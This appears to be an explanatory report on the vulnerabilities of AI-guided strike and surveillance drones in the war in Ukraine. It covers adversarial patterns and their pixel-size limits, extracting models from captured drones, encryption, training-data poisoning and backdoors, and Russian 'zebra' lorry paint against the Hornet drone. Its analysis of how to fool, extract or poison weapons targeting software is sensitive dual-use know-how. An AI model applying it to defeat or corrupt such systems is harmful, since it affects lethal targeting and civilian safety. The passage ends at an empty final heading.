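Scaleout explained how such a system works in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), its account of a test in snow and fog at −18°C. Tom's Hardware treats this test as a separate event. The detector was YOLOv8 Nano, a small model of about 10.7 megabytes, according to its developer, Ultralytics. It ran on a board that hobbyists can buy and took about 30 milliseconds per frame.

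The software calculates the distance to a vehicle from the size of the detector's box and the known size of that type of vehicle. It then combines that distance with the drone's position and orientation to locate the vehicle on the map. The error in a single frame was between 0.5 and 5 per cent. Averaging many frames, with more weight for confident detections, brought the estimate to within 1 to 2 metres.

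A scoring formula then ranks the vehicles. If the chosen vehicle disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps searching. When the detector finds it again, the drone uses the image to steer towards it.

The trial fits what Azhnyuk had told the Kyiv Independent a few months earlier, that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but mass deployment was "nowhere in sight". DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) quoted the remark on 26 October 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the Swedish system has no NATO procurement order and has not been used in combat. Russia may have gone further. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe software chose the final target for several Russian drones, including one whose debris killed three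 civilians in July 2026.

### Errors that would matter to a strike drone

Several of the attacks on civilian drones are of no use against these drones. Distance-pulling doesn't help the defender when the drone is meant to hit its target. The Fourth Law's module has a single camera, fixed where an FPV drone normally carries its front camera. It therefore lacks the gimbal that acoustic attacks shake and the second camera needed for attacks that use glare to create a mismatch between two images.

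Losing the target is more serious for a strike drone than for a consumer drone, because the operator cannot select the target again once the link has failed. Older attacks that only make a tracker lose its target are therefore more relevant to target lock than FlyTrap is, though most are impractical outdoors.

The lock can also move to another object. ISW describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3, a winged strike drone, locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. ISW lists this among the glitches in the drone's lock, and there is no evidence that anyone caused it on purpose.

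A small shift in the point of impact would be hard to notice. CSIS reports that operators expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" and not at an exact point. VGI-9 will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its most vulnerable part. An error of a metre could still mean that a hit only damages the tank instead of destroying it.

A wrong label can affect an attack only if the drone's software uses labels. With AURA AI, the pilot can reject a wrong label before confirming the attack. The Swedish system chooses which vehicle to attack partly by its label, and nobody has to confirm the choice.

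Unlike a simple target lock, Scaleout's method also uses the size of the box to calculate distance. If the box is 20 per cent too small, the calculated distance is 25 per cent too long, and a vehicle 300 metres away appears to be at 375. A wrong label can also distort the distance. If the software mistakes a vehicle 12 metres long for a type 6 metres long, it calculates half the true distance. Averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. A consistent error shrinks as the drone approaches, and the last part of the flight relies on the image. The error would do most harm if the drone lost sight of the vehicle and flew to an incorrect remembered position.

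Scaleout's drones share their detections with one another when they are linked. NORDA plans to connect Underdog to software that coordinates several aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics plan integration of swarm and terminal-guidance autonomy*. A false detection could then spread to the whole group. But a second drone looking from a different direction might reveal the error, since the umbrella and the roof decals became less effective as the viewing angle changed.

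A surveillance drone that keeps its distance from a person or vehicle is much closer to the civilian case. By early 2025, Skydio, whose tracking software began in consumer drones, had sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, mainly for reconnaissance. CSIS describes them as finding and tracking targets, but does not say whether they use the size of the box around a target to keep a set distance. The X10D also builds a three-dimensional map from six navigation cameras. At close range, the map could give it a second measure of distance, which the consumer drones in the umbrella tests either lacked or did not use to stop the approach.

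### How large a pattern appears

Distance also limits printed patterns. A camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree horizontal field of view has a focal length of 554 pixels. Under the pinhole camera model, an object s metres wide at a distance of d metres spans 554·s/d pixels. The table shows this span for a pattern 1 metre wide and a vehicle 7 metres long, along with the time a drone flying at 20 metres a second would take to reach the target.

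| Distance | 1 m pattern | 7 m vehicle | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.6 pixels | 4 pixels | 50 s |
| 500 m | 1.1 pixels | 8 pixels | 25 s |
| 300 m | 1.8 pixels | 13 pixels | 15 s |
| 100 m | 5.5 pixels | 39 pixels | 5 s |
| 55 m | 10 pixels | 71 pixels | 2.8 s |
| 12 m | 46 pixels | 323 pixels | 0.6 s |

At 12 metres, where the larger consumer drone began its flights towards the umbrella, the pattern spans 46 pixels and the camera can resolve its shapes. At 300 metres it spans fewer than 2 pixels, too few to show any of the design. At 1 kilometre it covers about half a pixel and blends into its surroundings. A pattern this size cannot affect lock-on, except perhaps by slightly changing the vehicle's average colour.

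The vehicle is also only eight pixels long at 500 metres, which makes the complaint about FPV cameras that ISW quotes plausible. For the vehicle to be 30 pixels long at 1 kilometre, the camera would need a focal length of nearly 4,300 pixels, about eight times that of the example. The longer ranges that makers advertise therefore probably depend on better cameras, narrower lenses, or a pilot who has already picked out the target.

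Tenfold optical zoom multiplies the focal length by ten, so the 1-metre pattern spans 18 pixels at 300 metres and 5.5 at 1 kilometre. The field of view narrows from 60 degrees to less than 7, so a moving target can leave the picture more easily. Digital zoom enlarges the existing pixels without recovering any detail. CSIS mentions enlarged views on both VGI-9 and The Fourth Law's module but doesn't say whether the zoom is optical or digital.

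A strike drone without zoom sees the pattern clearly only very late in its approach. Suppose the drone can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, roughly what a quadcopter manages when it tilts by 45 degrees. In t seconds, a false reading could move it sideways by at most ½·10·t² metres. If the pattern takes effect only at 12 metres, the drone has 0.6 seconds left and can move 1.8 metres. A drone approaching a 7-metre vehicle from the side and aimed at its middle would still hit it.

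If the pattern worked from 55 metres, the drone would have almost 2.8 seconds and could move about 38 metres, more than enough to miss. But at that distance the pattern would be only 10 pixels wide, about the size at which the printed patterns of Hartnett and colleagues failed over the Californian desert. It would also have to keep working as it grew to several times that size in the image. A larger pattern reaches a given pixel width from farther away and so leaves more time, but it still has to work across the same range of sizes.

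The time limit does not apply to a surveillance drone. Its camera, at tenfold zoom from 300 metres away, would record the same pattern at 18 pixels for as long as the drone kept filming.

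## What a captured drone reveals about its software

In the civilian experiments, the strongest attacks came from researchers who had full access to the victim's model. An enemy may be able to recover the model from a captured drone, since every AI-guided strike drone carries one across the front line and some come down without exploding. Most public information about such wrecks concerns Russian drones that Ukrainian investigators have taken apart. The best known is the V2U, a winged strike drone whose first known combat use was in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

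### Parts and inferences in the V2U

Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025) quotes a description of the drone released on 9 June 2025 by HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate. The computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for running neural networks on robots. The image sensor came from Sony in Japan and a relay came from the Irish company TE Connectivity. Most of the other parts were Chinese, including the motor, satellite receiver, solid-state drive and rangefinder. The modem had Russian markings but Chinese electronics inside. It used a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card and let a pilot fly the drone by video.

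HUR was more tentative about navigation. It found only one satellite receiver and inferred that the Russians had probably given up on satellite navigation because of jamming. It presumed that the drone compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. The drive's reported capacity, which Long War Journal gives as 128 gigabytes, is consistent with this. If each pixel is half a metre across and uses three bytes, a square kilometre of uncompressed imagery takes up 12 megabytes, so the drive could hold about 10,700 square kilometres. One estimate puts the drone's range at 60 kilometres, and the drive could hold images of nearly the whole area within that distance of the launch site.

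HUR also stated, without a similar hedge, that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, but a list of parts cannot establish that. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* comes closer to establishing it, because it draws on an analysis of recovered software. It says the drone "reportedly" runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a public object detector. It also describes the recognition as based on contrast, shape and motion rather than on classifying objects, which is odd because YOLOv5 assigns a class label to every object it detects.

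The drone's behaviour is ambiguous too. In May 2025, seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. CSIS treats this as evidence that the group chose its own targets. But V2Us that came down in June and July still had modems, so a pilot may have chosen them. CSIS reports that V2Us from October and November had no modem, and concludes that Russia had moved to fully autonomous operation. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* describes a V2U found in February 2026 with a Chinese mesh modem, which passes signals from drone to drone. Russia may be flying several versions, or its engineers may have decided to restore a link.

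### An unencrypted module in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, hit a building near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in the attack that killed three civilians. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the modules from this attack and from intact test drones were unencrypted. Investigators could therefore open the stored terrain images and the code that specified which classes of object the drone would attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also describes the object-recognition code as readable.

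Accounts of those classes differ. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* mentions propane tanks, while Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* mentions petrol stations. The evidence for autonomy is still stronger than it was for the early V2Us, because the drones had no remote-control antennas and air defence officials detected no radio traffic from the group. But the drone crashed before reaching any target, and because operators had sent it to that particular petrol station, the software may only have had to pick an aim point within a small area.

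Two other finds show how much investigators infer from the Jetson alone. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports HUR's examination of a new version of the long-range Shahed. *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile* quotes HUR as saying only that the module in this cruise missile "may indicate" the use of AI.

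| Weapon | Recovered | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| V2U, June 2025 | Jetson Orin, Sony sensor, drive, rangefinder, modem | Map matching, independent choice of targets |
| V2U, October–November 2025 | Similar drone without a modem | Fully autonomous flight |
| Shahed MS, June 2025 | Jetson Orin, infrared camera | Independent search for targets |
| Molniya, July 2026 | Jetson Orin, terrain images, code with target classes | Software chose the final aim point |
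| S-71 missile, August 2026 | Jetson Orin | Possible use of AI |

None of these accounts mentions the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which an attacker needs for a white-box attack. On an unencrypted drive, the weights would normally be in a file that the recognition code loads. Ukrainian investigators therefore probably have at least one Russian model, although they have not said so.

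### What an attacker can do with each find

A wrecked drone is useful even if its drive can't be read. An engineer can work out from the sensor and lens how many pixels a vehicle or a painted pattern will span at a given distance. The processor limits how large the model can be, and if there is a rangefinder, the software may have a second measure of distance. If the computer still works, the engineer can feed it video and watch how it responds, which gives black-box access with unlimited attempts and without extracting anything.

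Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian FPV drone with an Orange Pi 5, a $120–150 hobby computer that runs Android or Linux. Because this kind of computer is familiar, anyone who examines one can use ordinary tools and public documentation.

An attacker who has the weights of the drone's model no longer has to rely on an attack transferring from a different model. But a printed pattern can still fail outdoors, as Hartnett and colleagues' patterns did even though the team had full access to its detectors.

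A list of target classes can help with much cruder measures. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. They needed only an idea of which objects the drones targeted, not the model's weights. No published evidence shows whether the sheeting works.

An outsider can sometimes learn about a drone's software without a wreck. A Russian operator of the Lancet strike drone told an interviewer that an AI feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. CSIS suspects that this is IRRA, software that the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, advertises for civilian drones that inspect energy infrastructure and look for fires. If so, an outsider could study the civilian product instead of the weapon. However, a similar name is weak evidence, and ZALA may have retrained the military version on very different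 images.

### Recovering a model, and attacking its public ancestor

Research on other devices suggests that extracting a model is often easy. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined phone apps that run machine-learning models and found that 41 per cent left their models completely unprotected. Among the apps that did use protection, fairly simple methods could still extract models from 66 per cent while the app was running. An encrypted model has to be decrypted before the processor can use it, and a readable copy may exist in memory at that point.

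Even when memory is carefully controlled, a network's parameters can leak through the electromagnetic signals a board emits while calculating. *BarraCUDA* (2025), by Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, showed that an attacker can recover parameters this way from Nvidia Jetson boards. This laboratory attack requires a working board and many repeated measurements, so it is better suited to a drone that landed intact with a flat battery than to one that crashed at full speed.

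An attacker who fails to extract the model may still know which public model the drone's makers started from. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang, Yao and colleagues altered images so that the public model's internal features resembled those of a different object. The altered images also fooled models derived from the public one. The attack worked best when the derived model had kept most of the public model's layers unchanged, and retraining more of the network weakened it.

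Those were classifiers of faces, irises, flowers and traffic signs, and the changes to the images were digital. Whether such an attack works on a drone depends largely on how thoroughly engineers retrained the public model. A team with little footage may freeze the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, and adjust only the rest. This saves computing time but leaves more of the public model intact. A team with a large archive of combat video can retrain every layer. Neither Russian nor Ukrainian developers appear to have published which approach they use, so an attacker who knows that the V2U started from YOLOv5 has a sensible starting point but can't be sure of success.

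### Keys, erasure and new models

Encryption protects a model only if the key is not stored next to it. Target lock has to work without help from the ground, so the drone must either carry the key or receive it before launch.

The Jetson Orin supports the first approach. A manufacturer can permanently write a secret into the chip, and the start-up software uses it to unlock the drive, so someone who removes the drive can't read it. But if the captor has the complete computer and it still starts up, it will unlock the drive. The manufacturer therefore also has to make the computer reject altered software and close the ports through which an engineer could log in. The hardware in the Russian modules in Zaporizhzhia supported these protections, but the builder apparently didn't turn them on.

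A pilot can instead enter a code before take-off. VGI-9, the Ukrainian targeting module, requires a PIN before each mission, and CSIS notes that an enemy without the PIN cannot use a captured drone's targeting. The enemy may still be able to read the model. If the PIN only enables a function on the screen, the model file may be unprotected. If the software derives the encryption key from the PIN, a short PIN offers little protection once the enemy has copied the drive. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible combinations, and a computer trying one per second would get through them all in under three hours. CSIS does not say how long the PIN is or whether it plays a role in encryption.

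Loss of the radio link is a poor trigger for erasing a lost drone's model, because target lock is meant to work in that situation. A better method is to keep the model's decryption key only in working memory, which loses its contents without power, so a crash that disconnects the battery also destroys the key. A drone caught in a net might stay powered for some time, but a timer could erase the key. Militarnyi gives the V2U's flight time as up to an hour, so erasing the key 70 minutes after launch would not interrupt a mission.

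Replacing the model regularly limits the value of a successful extraction. Suppose an enemy needs three weeks to recover a drone, extract its model, compute a pattern that fools it and paint that pattern on vehicles. If the drone's makers release a new model every four weeks, the pattern has at most one week of use against the version it was made for. If they release one every two weeks, that version is replaced before the pattern is ready. The benefit is smaller if each new model is only slightly different from the last, because some weaknesses probably remain.

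CSIS claims in its 2025 study that sophisticated encryption slows Russian efforts to copy Ukrainian systems and preserves Ukraine's lead in drone autonomy, whereas an adversary can copy hardware within weeks. It cites no test, captured module or named interviewee to support the claim about encryption. The readable Russian modules show what an army can lose without encryption, but not that Ukraine's encryption holds.

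There is also reason to doubt the second half of the claim. Russia was already flying the V2U in combat in February 2025, the month before the CSIS study appeared. The drone used a commercially available module and, reportedly, a publicly available model, so Russia apparently did not need to decrypt a Ukrainian drone to build it. Encryption may be more useful for hiding a model's particular weaknesses than for preventing a rival from building a similar one, but the CSIS study discusses only copying.

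### Corruption before the first flight

An enemy who can influence a drone's training or supply does not need to capture one. Training data is the most exposed part. Ukrainian companies collect some of theirs from social media, according to CSIS, and the maker of the ZIR targeting kit trained its model on open-source data. Russian units and their supporters post to the same platforms and could stage or edit footage in the hope that a Ukrainian developer would download it.

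*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how cheap it can be to poison training data. Large public datasets often consist of links to images, and some of the linked web addresses have expired. The team could have replaced 0.01 per cent of the images in a major dataset for about $60 by buying those addresses. In a specialised military dataset of 20,000 images, the same share would be two images. An attacker would therefore need to poison very few images in a small dataset, but people would also have a better chance of inspecting every image in it.

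An attacker who controlled the labels would have more power than one who controlled the images. CSIS reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry lacked the staff to label its own footage, so volunteers and private companies helped. The ministry introduced common labelling standards, which make honest work consistent but would not necessarily expose an infiltrator. Testing a model on the ministry's separate collection of images should show whether it has become generally worse, but would reveal a backdoor, a hidden flaw activated by a specific trigger, only if one of the images happened to contain that trigger.

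Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated such a trigger in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a road-sign detector that worked normally but classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it. When they retrained their American sign model to recognize Swedish signs, the trigger partly survived, and the sticker still reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. This matters for drones because many developers start with a downloaded model. However, there is no public report of a hidden trigger in an official YOLO release or in the model of any fielded drone.

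Attackers have compromised software that developers use to obtain object-detection models. In December 2024, someone inserted a cryptocurrency miner into several releases of Ultralytics' package for running its YOLO detectors. The intruder wanted computing power and did not alter the detectors, but the same access could have delivered altered weights to everyone who installed those versions. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping a copy of a release they have checked instead of automatically downloading the latest one.

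Frequent retraining helps against extraction but makes poisoning easier, because it needs a steady supply of new data and leaves less time to check it. One defense is to accept only footage from one's own aircraft. Mushtra-E, a retraining system from the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt, does this, according to CSIS. The restriction keeps out edited video, but an adversary can still stage scenes for the aircraft to film.

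Hardware is harder to check than data, and both armies depend on commercial parts. CSIS identified 705 components relevant to AI in Russian unmanned systems and found that American firms accounted for 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. These parts reach Russia through resellers, any of whom could in principle alter a board on the way. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it cannot track its products after sale. The V2U's modem also shows that the markings on a part may not identify who made its electronics.

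Sabotage of drone equipment has already happened in this war. In February 2025, Russian state media reported that video goggles donated to drone pilots had exploded when switched on. That attack targeted the pilots rather than their drones' perception. No one has publicly identified a fielded drone that an enemy had misled by altering its camera, computer or training data. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because a strike drone that misses usually destroys the evidence.

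## Striped trucks, tyres and decoys in the war in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army lorries with bold white stripes began to circulate on Telegram. Russian bloggers explained the paint as a defence against the Hornet, an American-made strike drone that uses AI to find vehicles on roads far behind the front. This is plausible, because the stripes might well confuse a detector that was not trained on images of them. But no one appears to have published a measurement of their effect by early December. A person also normally approves the Hornet's targets.

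### What the photographs show

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) gives the fullest description of the painted lorries. The photographs show two makes of heavy lorry, Ural and KamAZ, and two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most of each vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The white paint may lie directly on the standard dark green or on an added coat of black. There is no public count of painted lorries, and the location of one KamAZ in widely shared images is unknown, according to SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks*.

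The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL thought the swirls were a later design, and possibly a sign that the painters were already changing their patterns. But Newdick described both designs on 1 June, only days after the first photographs, so two units may have painted their lorries differently.

The evidence for the stripes' purpose is indirect. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) reports that they were meant to counter the Hornet's optics, and Lenta.ru calls them an experiment and credits the images to a Telegram channel. Neither the Russian defence ministry nor the soldiers who painted the trucks seem to have explained them publicly. In a France 24 article carried by Modern Ghana, *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare specialist at Cornell University, still considers the purpose almost certain, because lorries are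 among the most important targets in the war. The timing also fits, since Ukraine had greatly increased its attacks on supply roads that spring.

The pattern resembles the "dazzle" paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917, which made it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed. Ukrainian analysts cited by UNIAN argue that dazzle makes little sense against machine vision, because it was meant to defeat optical rangefinders and worked only for large ships at long distances. They may be right about the ships, but a lorry doesn't need to disguise its course. It only has to look different from the lorries in the drone's training images to avoid recognition.

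### How the Hornet finds a lorry

Perennial Autonomy, a company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet drone but publishes almost no specifications for it. Most public details come from Russian examinations of wrecks, which *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) summarises for the Ukrainian site Militarnyi. The drone weighs about 15 kilograms, has a wingspan of 2.2 metres and carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms. Estimates of its price range from about $4,600 to $6,000.

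The Hornet usually flies along a road at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and no higher than 200 metres. One camera points down and the other forwards. According to Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets*, the drone navigates by comparing the downward view with a stored map, while onboard software compares the vehicles it sees ahead with a database. Shumlianskyi says the drone can acquire a target from 300 to 500 metres away on average, a distance it covers in 9 to 18 seconds at cruising speed.

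The operator sees prompts naming the type of each detected target and chooses which to attack. In footage described by Forces News, the label on one vehicle changes from "Manual" to "Unknown" to "Veh Arm", short for armoured vehicle, before the drone strikes. RFE/RL calls this a "choose-and-forget" attack, because the drone completes it without further steering.

RFE/RL dates the Hornet's use to spring 2026, but Shumlianskyi dates it to spring 2025. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov interviewed in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) offers a likely explanation. His unit had been receiving Hornets for almost a year, but the basic version could fly only 50 kilometres. The unit began using modified Hornets, which can fly up to 250 kilometres, in combat in about January or February 2026.

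According to a defence source cited in Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, and most of the strikes involved AI guidance and targeting. This doesn't show how often the software spotted a vehicle that the operator would have missed, the cases in which paint could make the most difference.

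### A lorry unlike the training images

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns from labelled pictures which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. Dark green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of the Russian invasion, would be obvious cues for a Russian army lorry. White stripes break up the green, may cover the Z, and add strong edges where the training pictures have none. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that this makes the lorry out of distribution, meaning that it differs from the examples the detector was trained on.

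The detector may give such a lorry a different label or a lower score without flagging it as unfamiliar. A lower score hides the lorry from the operator's prompts only if the score falls below the software's threshold. Newdick expects the paint to matter mainly while the drone is searching, not in the final attack. Once the drone has locked on, bold stripes could even make the lorry easier to track.

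Developers could teach a detector to rely on shape and ignore paint. It would cope better with stripes but would probably flag more civilian lorries. De Cubber points out that a detector trained on military buses should not also pick out school buses. Civilians drive KamAZ and Ural lorries too, and military and civilian traffic share the roads that Ukraine attacks. Paint is one of the few visible differences between an army lorry and a civilian one of the same model.

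The stripes have to work consistently throughout the drone's approach, because the software gets many chances to recognise the lorry. A modest drop in detection might not be enough. In 10 seconds at 30 frames a second, the software processes 300 images. If the detector had an independent 1 per cent chance of recognising the lorry in each image, it would do so at least once in 95 per cent of approaches. The chances are not actually independent, since the paint is the same in every frame and may cause the same error each time. The software may also require several detections in a row before it prompts the operator.

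The stripes also have to be visible to the drone's camera. Suppose each stripe is 30 centimetres wide and the drone has the wide-angle camera used in the earlier calculations for target lock, with a focal length of 554 pixels. At 400 metres, a 7-metre lorry spans about 10 pixels and each stripe less than half a pixel. The black and white merge into grey, so the lorry appears in an unusual colour but without stripes. With a lens three times as long, the lorry spans about 30 pixels and each stripe just over one, which is barely enough to separate light from dark. The focal length of the Hornet's camera is not public, so the stripes may be clear or invisible at the range where its software first looks for a target.

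### Why stripes are not a computed pattern

Painting white stripes on a lorry requires no knowledge of the drone's software, whereas an attacker computes an adversarial pattern against a particular model. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) generates such patterns against YOLO detectors, using a fixed palette and a Voronoi diagram, which divides a surface into cells around chosen points. The patterns look much more like ordinary army camouflage than the stripes do. The study tests them on images of clothing against many backgrounds, using four generations of YOLO.

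Russian engineers may not have been able to test patterns on the Hornet's own detector. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported in May that Russian forces had captured and dismantled a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work. The engineers could still have used a public detector as a substitute, though nothing in the photographs suggests that they did.

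Stripes have the advantage of not depending on one model's flaws. They could affect any detector trained only on lorries in standard colours, and a software update that fixes one model's weaknesses would not necessarily help. But nobody has tuned the stripes to fool a detector, so there is no reason to expect a large effect. The closest measurements come from Du and colleagues, who tested random roof patterns on stored images of cars and found that they clearly lowered a detector's confidence. Unfamiliar paint can evidently matter, but that study used different vehicles, patterns and models.

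Camouflage may also make a vehicle hard to identify without making it hard to find. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) includes a test set of real military vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. The vehicles mostly remain visible, but similar types are hard to tell apart. A striped lorry might likewise be detected but labelled wrongly or as "Unknown", and the operator could still inspect it. However, the test photographs were taken at close range from ground level, and a vehicle only 10 pixels long is much easier to miss altogether.

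### Heat and conspicuousness

Several experts expect thermal cameras to make the stripes useless. Branka Marijan, who studies military AI at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that dazzle paint doesn't change how a vehicle looks in infrared. This slightly overstates the case, because black paint gets warmer than white in sunshine and the stripes could show up in a thermal image, though they would not hide a hot engine. Nick Reynolds of the London defence institute RUSI, quoted in its *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), says the stripes' effectiveness depends largely on how a drone combines its cameras and whether the paint itself reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

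The objection about thermal cameras is weaker for the Hornet. The wrecks contained two daytime cameras, and Shumlianskyi mentions a thermal camera only as an experiment that Russian sources began reporting in early spring 2026. If most Hornets still fly without one, their software has to recognise lorries in visible light, where the stripes could have an effect. Other Ukrainian drones carry thermal cameras, and the paint would probably be much less effective against them.

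Striped lorries also stand out far more than green ones, so Newdick considers the stripes useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see them, even through a drone's camera. He adds that engineers could train drones to look for the pattern, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. Marijan warns that a detector trained too heavily on stripes might also react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design printed on a building. If drones searched for stripes, Russian soldiers could also paint stripes on wrecks to draw attacks away from working lorries.

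### The person who approves the strike

A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. The Azov officer said that the Hornet can recognise and attack a target without an operator if necessary, but that his unit's policy is to leave the decision to a person. Humphreys thinks a person would easily see through the paint. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military publication quoted in Vesti.bg's summary of a Telegraph article, expects the stripes to have little effect on an operator, except perhaps a psychological one.

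This safeguard works much better against false alarms than against missed targets. An operator can look at the picture and reject a bus that the software has marked as an army lorry, but nothing prompts the operator to look for a lorry that the software has missed. Someone watching a single video feed would probably still notice a striped lorry, but missed detections become more serious as an army relies more on the software to save operators' time. The Azov officer says that automatic recognition allows his unit to launch several drones at once, and RFE/RL describes one operator overseeing several as they search. An operator who divides attention equally between four feeds watches each one for a quarter of the time, and a lorry may be within range for only 9 seconds.

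Operators don't always need to identify a vehicle before attacking it. ArmyInform's *An Unknown Mutant* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drone pilots burned an armoured vehicle so heavily covered in improvised protection that they could not tell what it was. They presumably judged by where it was and what it was doing. Judging this way makes people hard to deceive with paint, but it also means human approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has identified the target. The risk of a mistaken attack is greater on a road with civilian traffic than on a front line where any armoured vehicle on the enemy's side is likely to be hostile.

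Painted markings could become more useful as AI takes over more of the operator's work. According to Infobae's Spanish edition of an Economist article, people still fly most combat drones remotely and are unlikely to be fooled by the markings. But Ukraine aims to build 10 million drones in 2026, and according to the article, AI is likely to do more of the work as numbers grow.

### New paint and new training data

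Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because Ukraine can retrain its detectors on images of striped lorries. He estimates that this would take thousands of images, after which the painters could change the design and Ukraine would have to retrain again. Drones that film the roads every day should collect enough images quickly if striped lorries are common. If they are rare, there will be few images to train on, but the paint will also be protecting few lorries.

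Engineers can generate artificial training examples instead of waiting for real ones. Newdick notes that developers can train recognition software quickly in a digital environment, and *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* explores using AI-edited images to prepare detectors for changes in a vehicle's appearance. The paper's set of real training images had only 24 pictures of each vehicle type. A team could train a detector on images of the same lorry in hundreds of invented paint schemes, so that the next real scheme would differ less from the training data.

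Newdick doubts that this would solve the problem, because the number of possible patterns is unlimited and programmers could spend a lot of time for little gain. But not every pattern requires separate training. A detector that has learned to recognise lorries in many different stripes may also recognise them in swirls. The main limit, as De Cubber described, is that the more varied the paint a detector accepts, the less it can use paint to tell army lorries from civilian ones. Even if the stripes no longer hide the lorries, they might still force Ukraine to choose between missing some military lorries and flagging more civilian ones.

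Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give specifics. Any retrained detector would need checking before use, since it could get better at detecting striped lorries but perform worse in other cases.

### No measured effect

The public verdicts on the stripes come from people who have taken a side in the war or from experts who have not tested them. A Ukrainian officer named Kolesnyk told UNITED24 Media that the paint would not stop his forces from burning the vehicles. The Azov officer said in June that Russia had no effective countermeasure of any kind. A Russian blogger quoted by France 24 wrote that the stripes were unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but that only combat would show whether they did. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) is titled as if it reported a finding,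 but it relies on Humphreys' explanation of how the paint could work and describes no experiment.

Strike totals cannot show whether the stripes protect lorries. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites analysts' assessment that there were 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, after increases every month since January. The first striped lorries appeared only at the end of May. According to the Telegraph article, medium-range strikes quadrupled between February and May, which is growth of almost 60 per cent a month. If 10 per cent of lorries had stripes and the paint halved their chance of being hit, the total would fall by only 5 per cent, too little to notice against such growth.

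Russia introduced other defences at the same time. The Azov officer described nets deep in the rear and men with shotguns posted every 50 metres along critical roads, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones now have Russian convoys riding out with four gun trucks* (2026) reports armed escorts for convoys. If a road where lorries had stripes saw fewer strikes, the guns might be the reason.

Videos of individual strikes are also poor evidence of whether the paint works. Footage of a burning striped lorry would show only that the paint sometimes fails, and nobody has claimed that it always works. If the software overlooked a lorry, there would be no strike footage to publish.

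Ukraine could easily test whether stripes reduce detection by flying the same drone past a plain lorry and a striped one of the same model, at several distances and in different light, and recording how often the software detected each. To show reliably that stripes had reduced detection from 80 to 60 per cent, it would need about 80 independent passes by each lorry. Ukraine may well have run a similar test already, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

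### Tyres on parked aircraft

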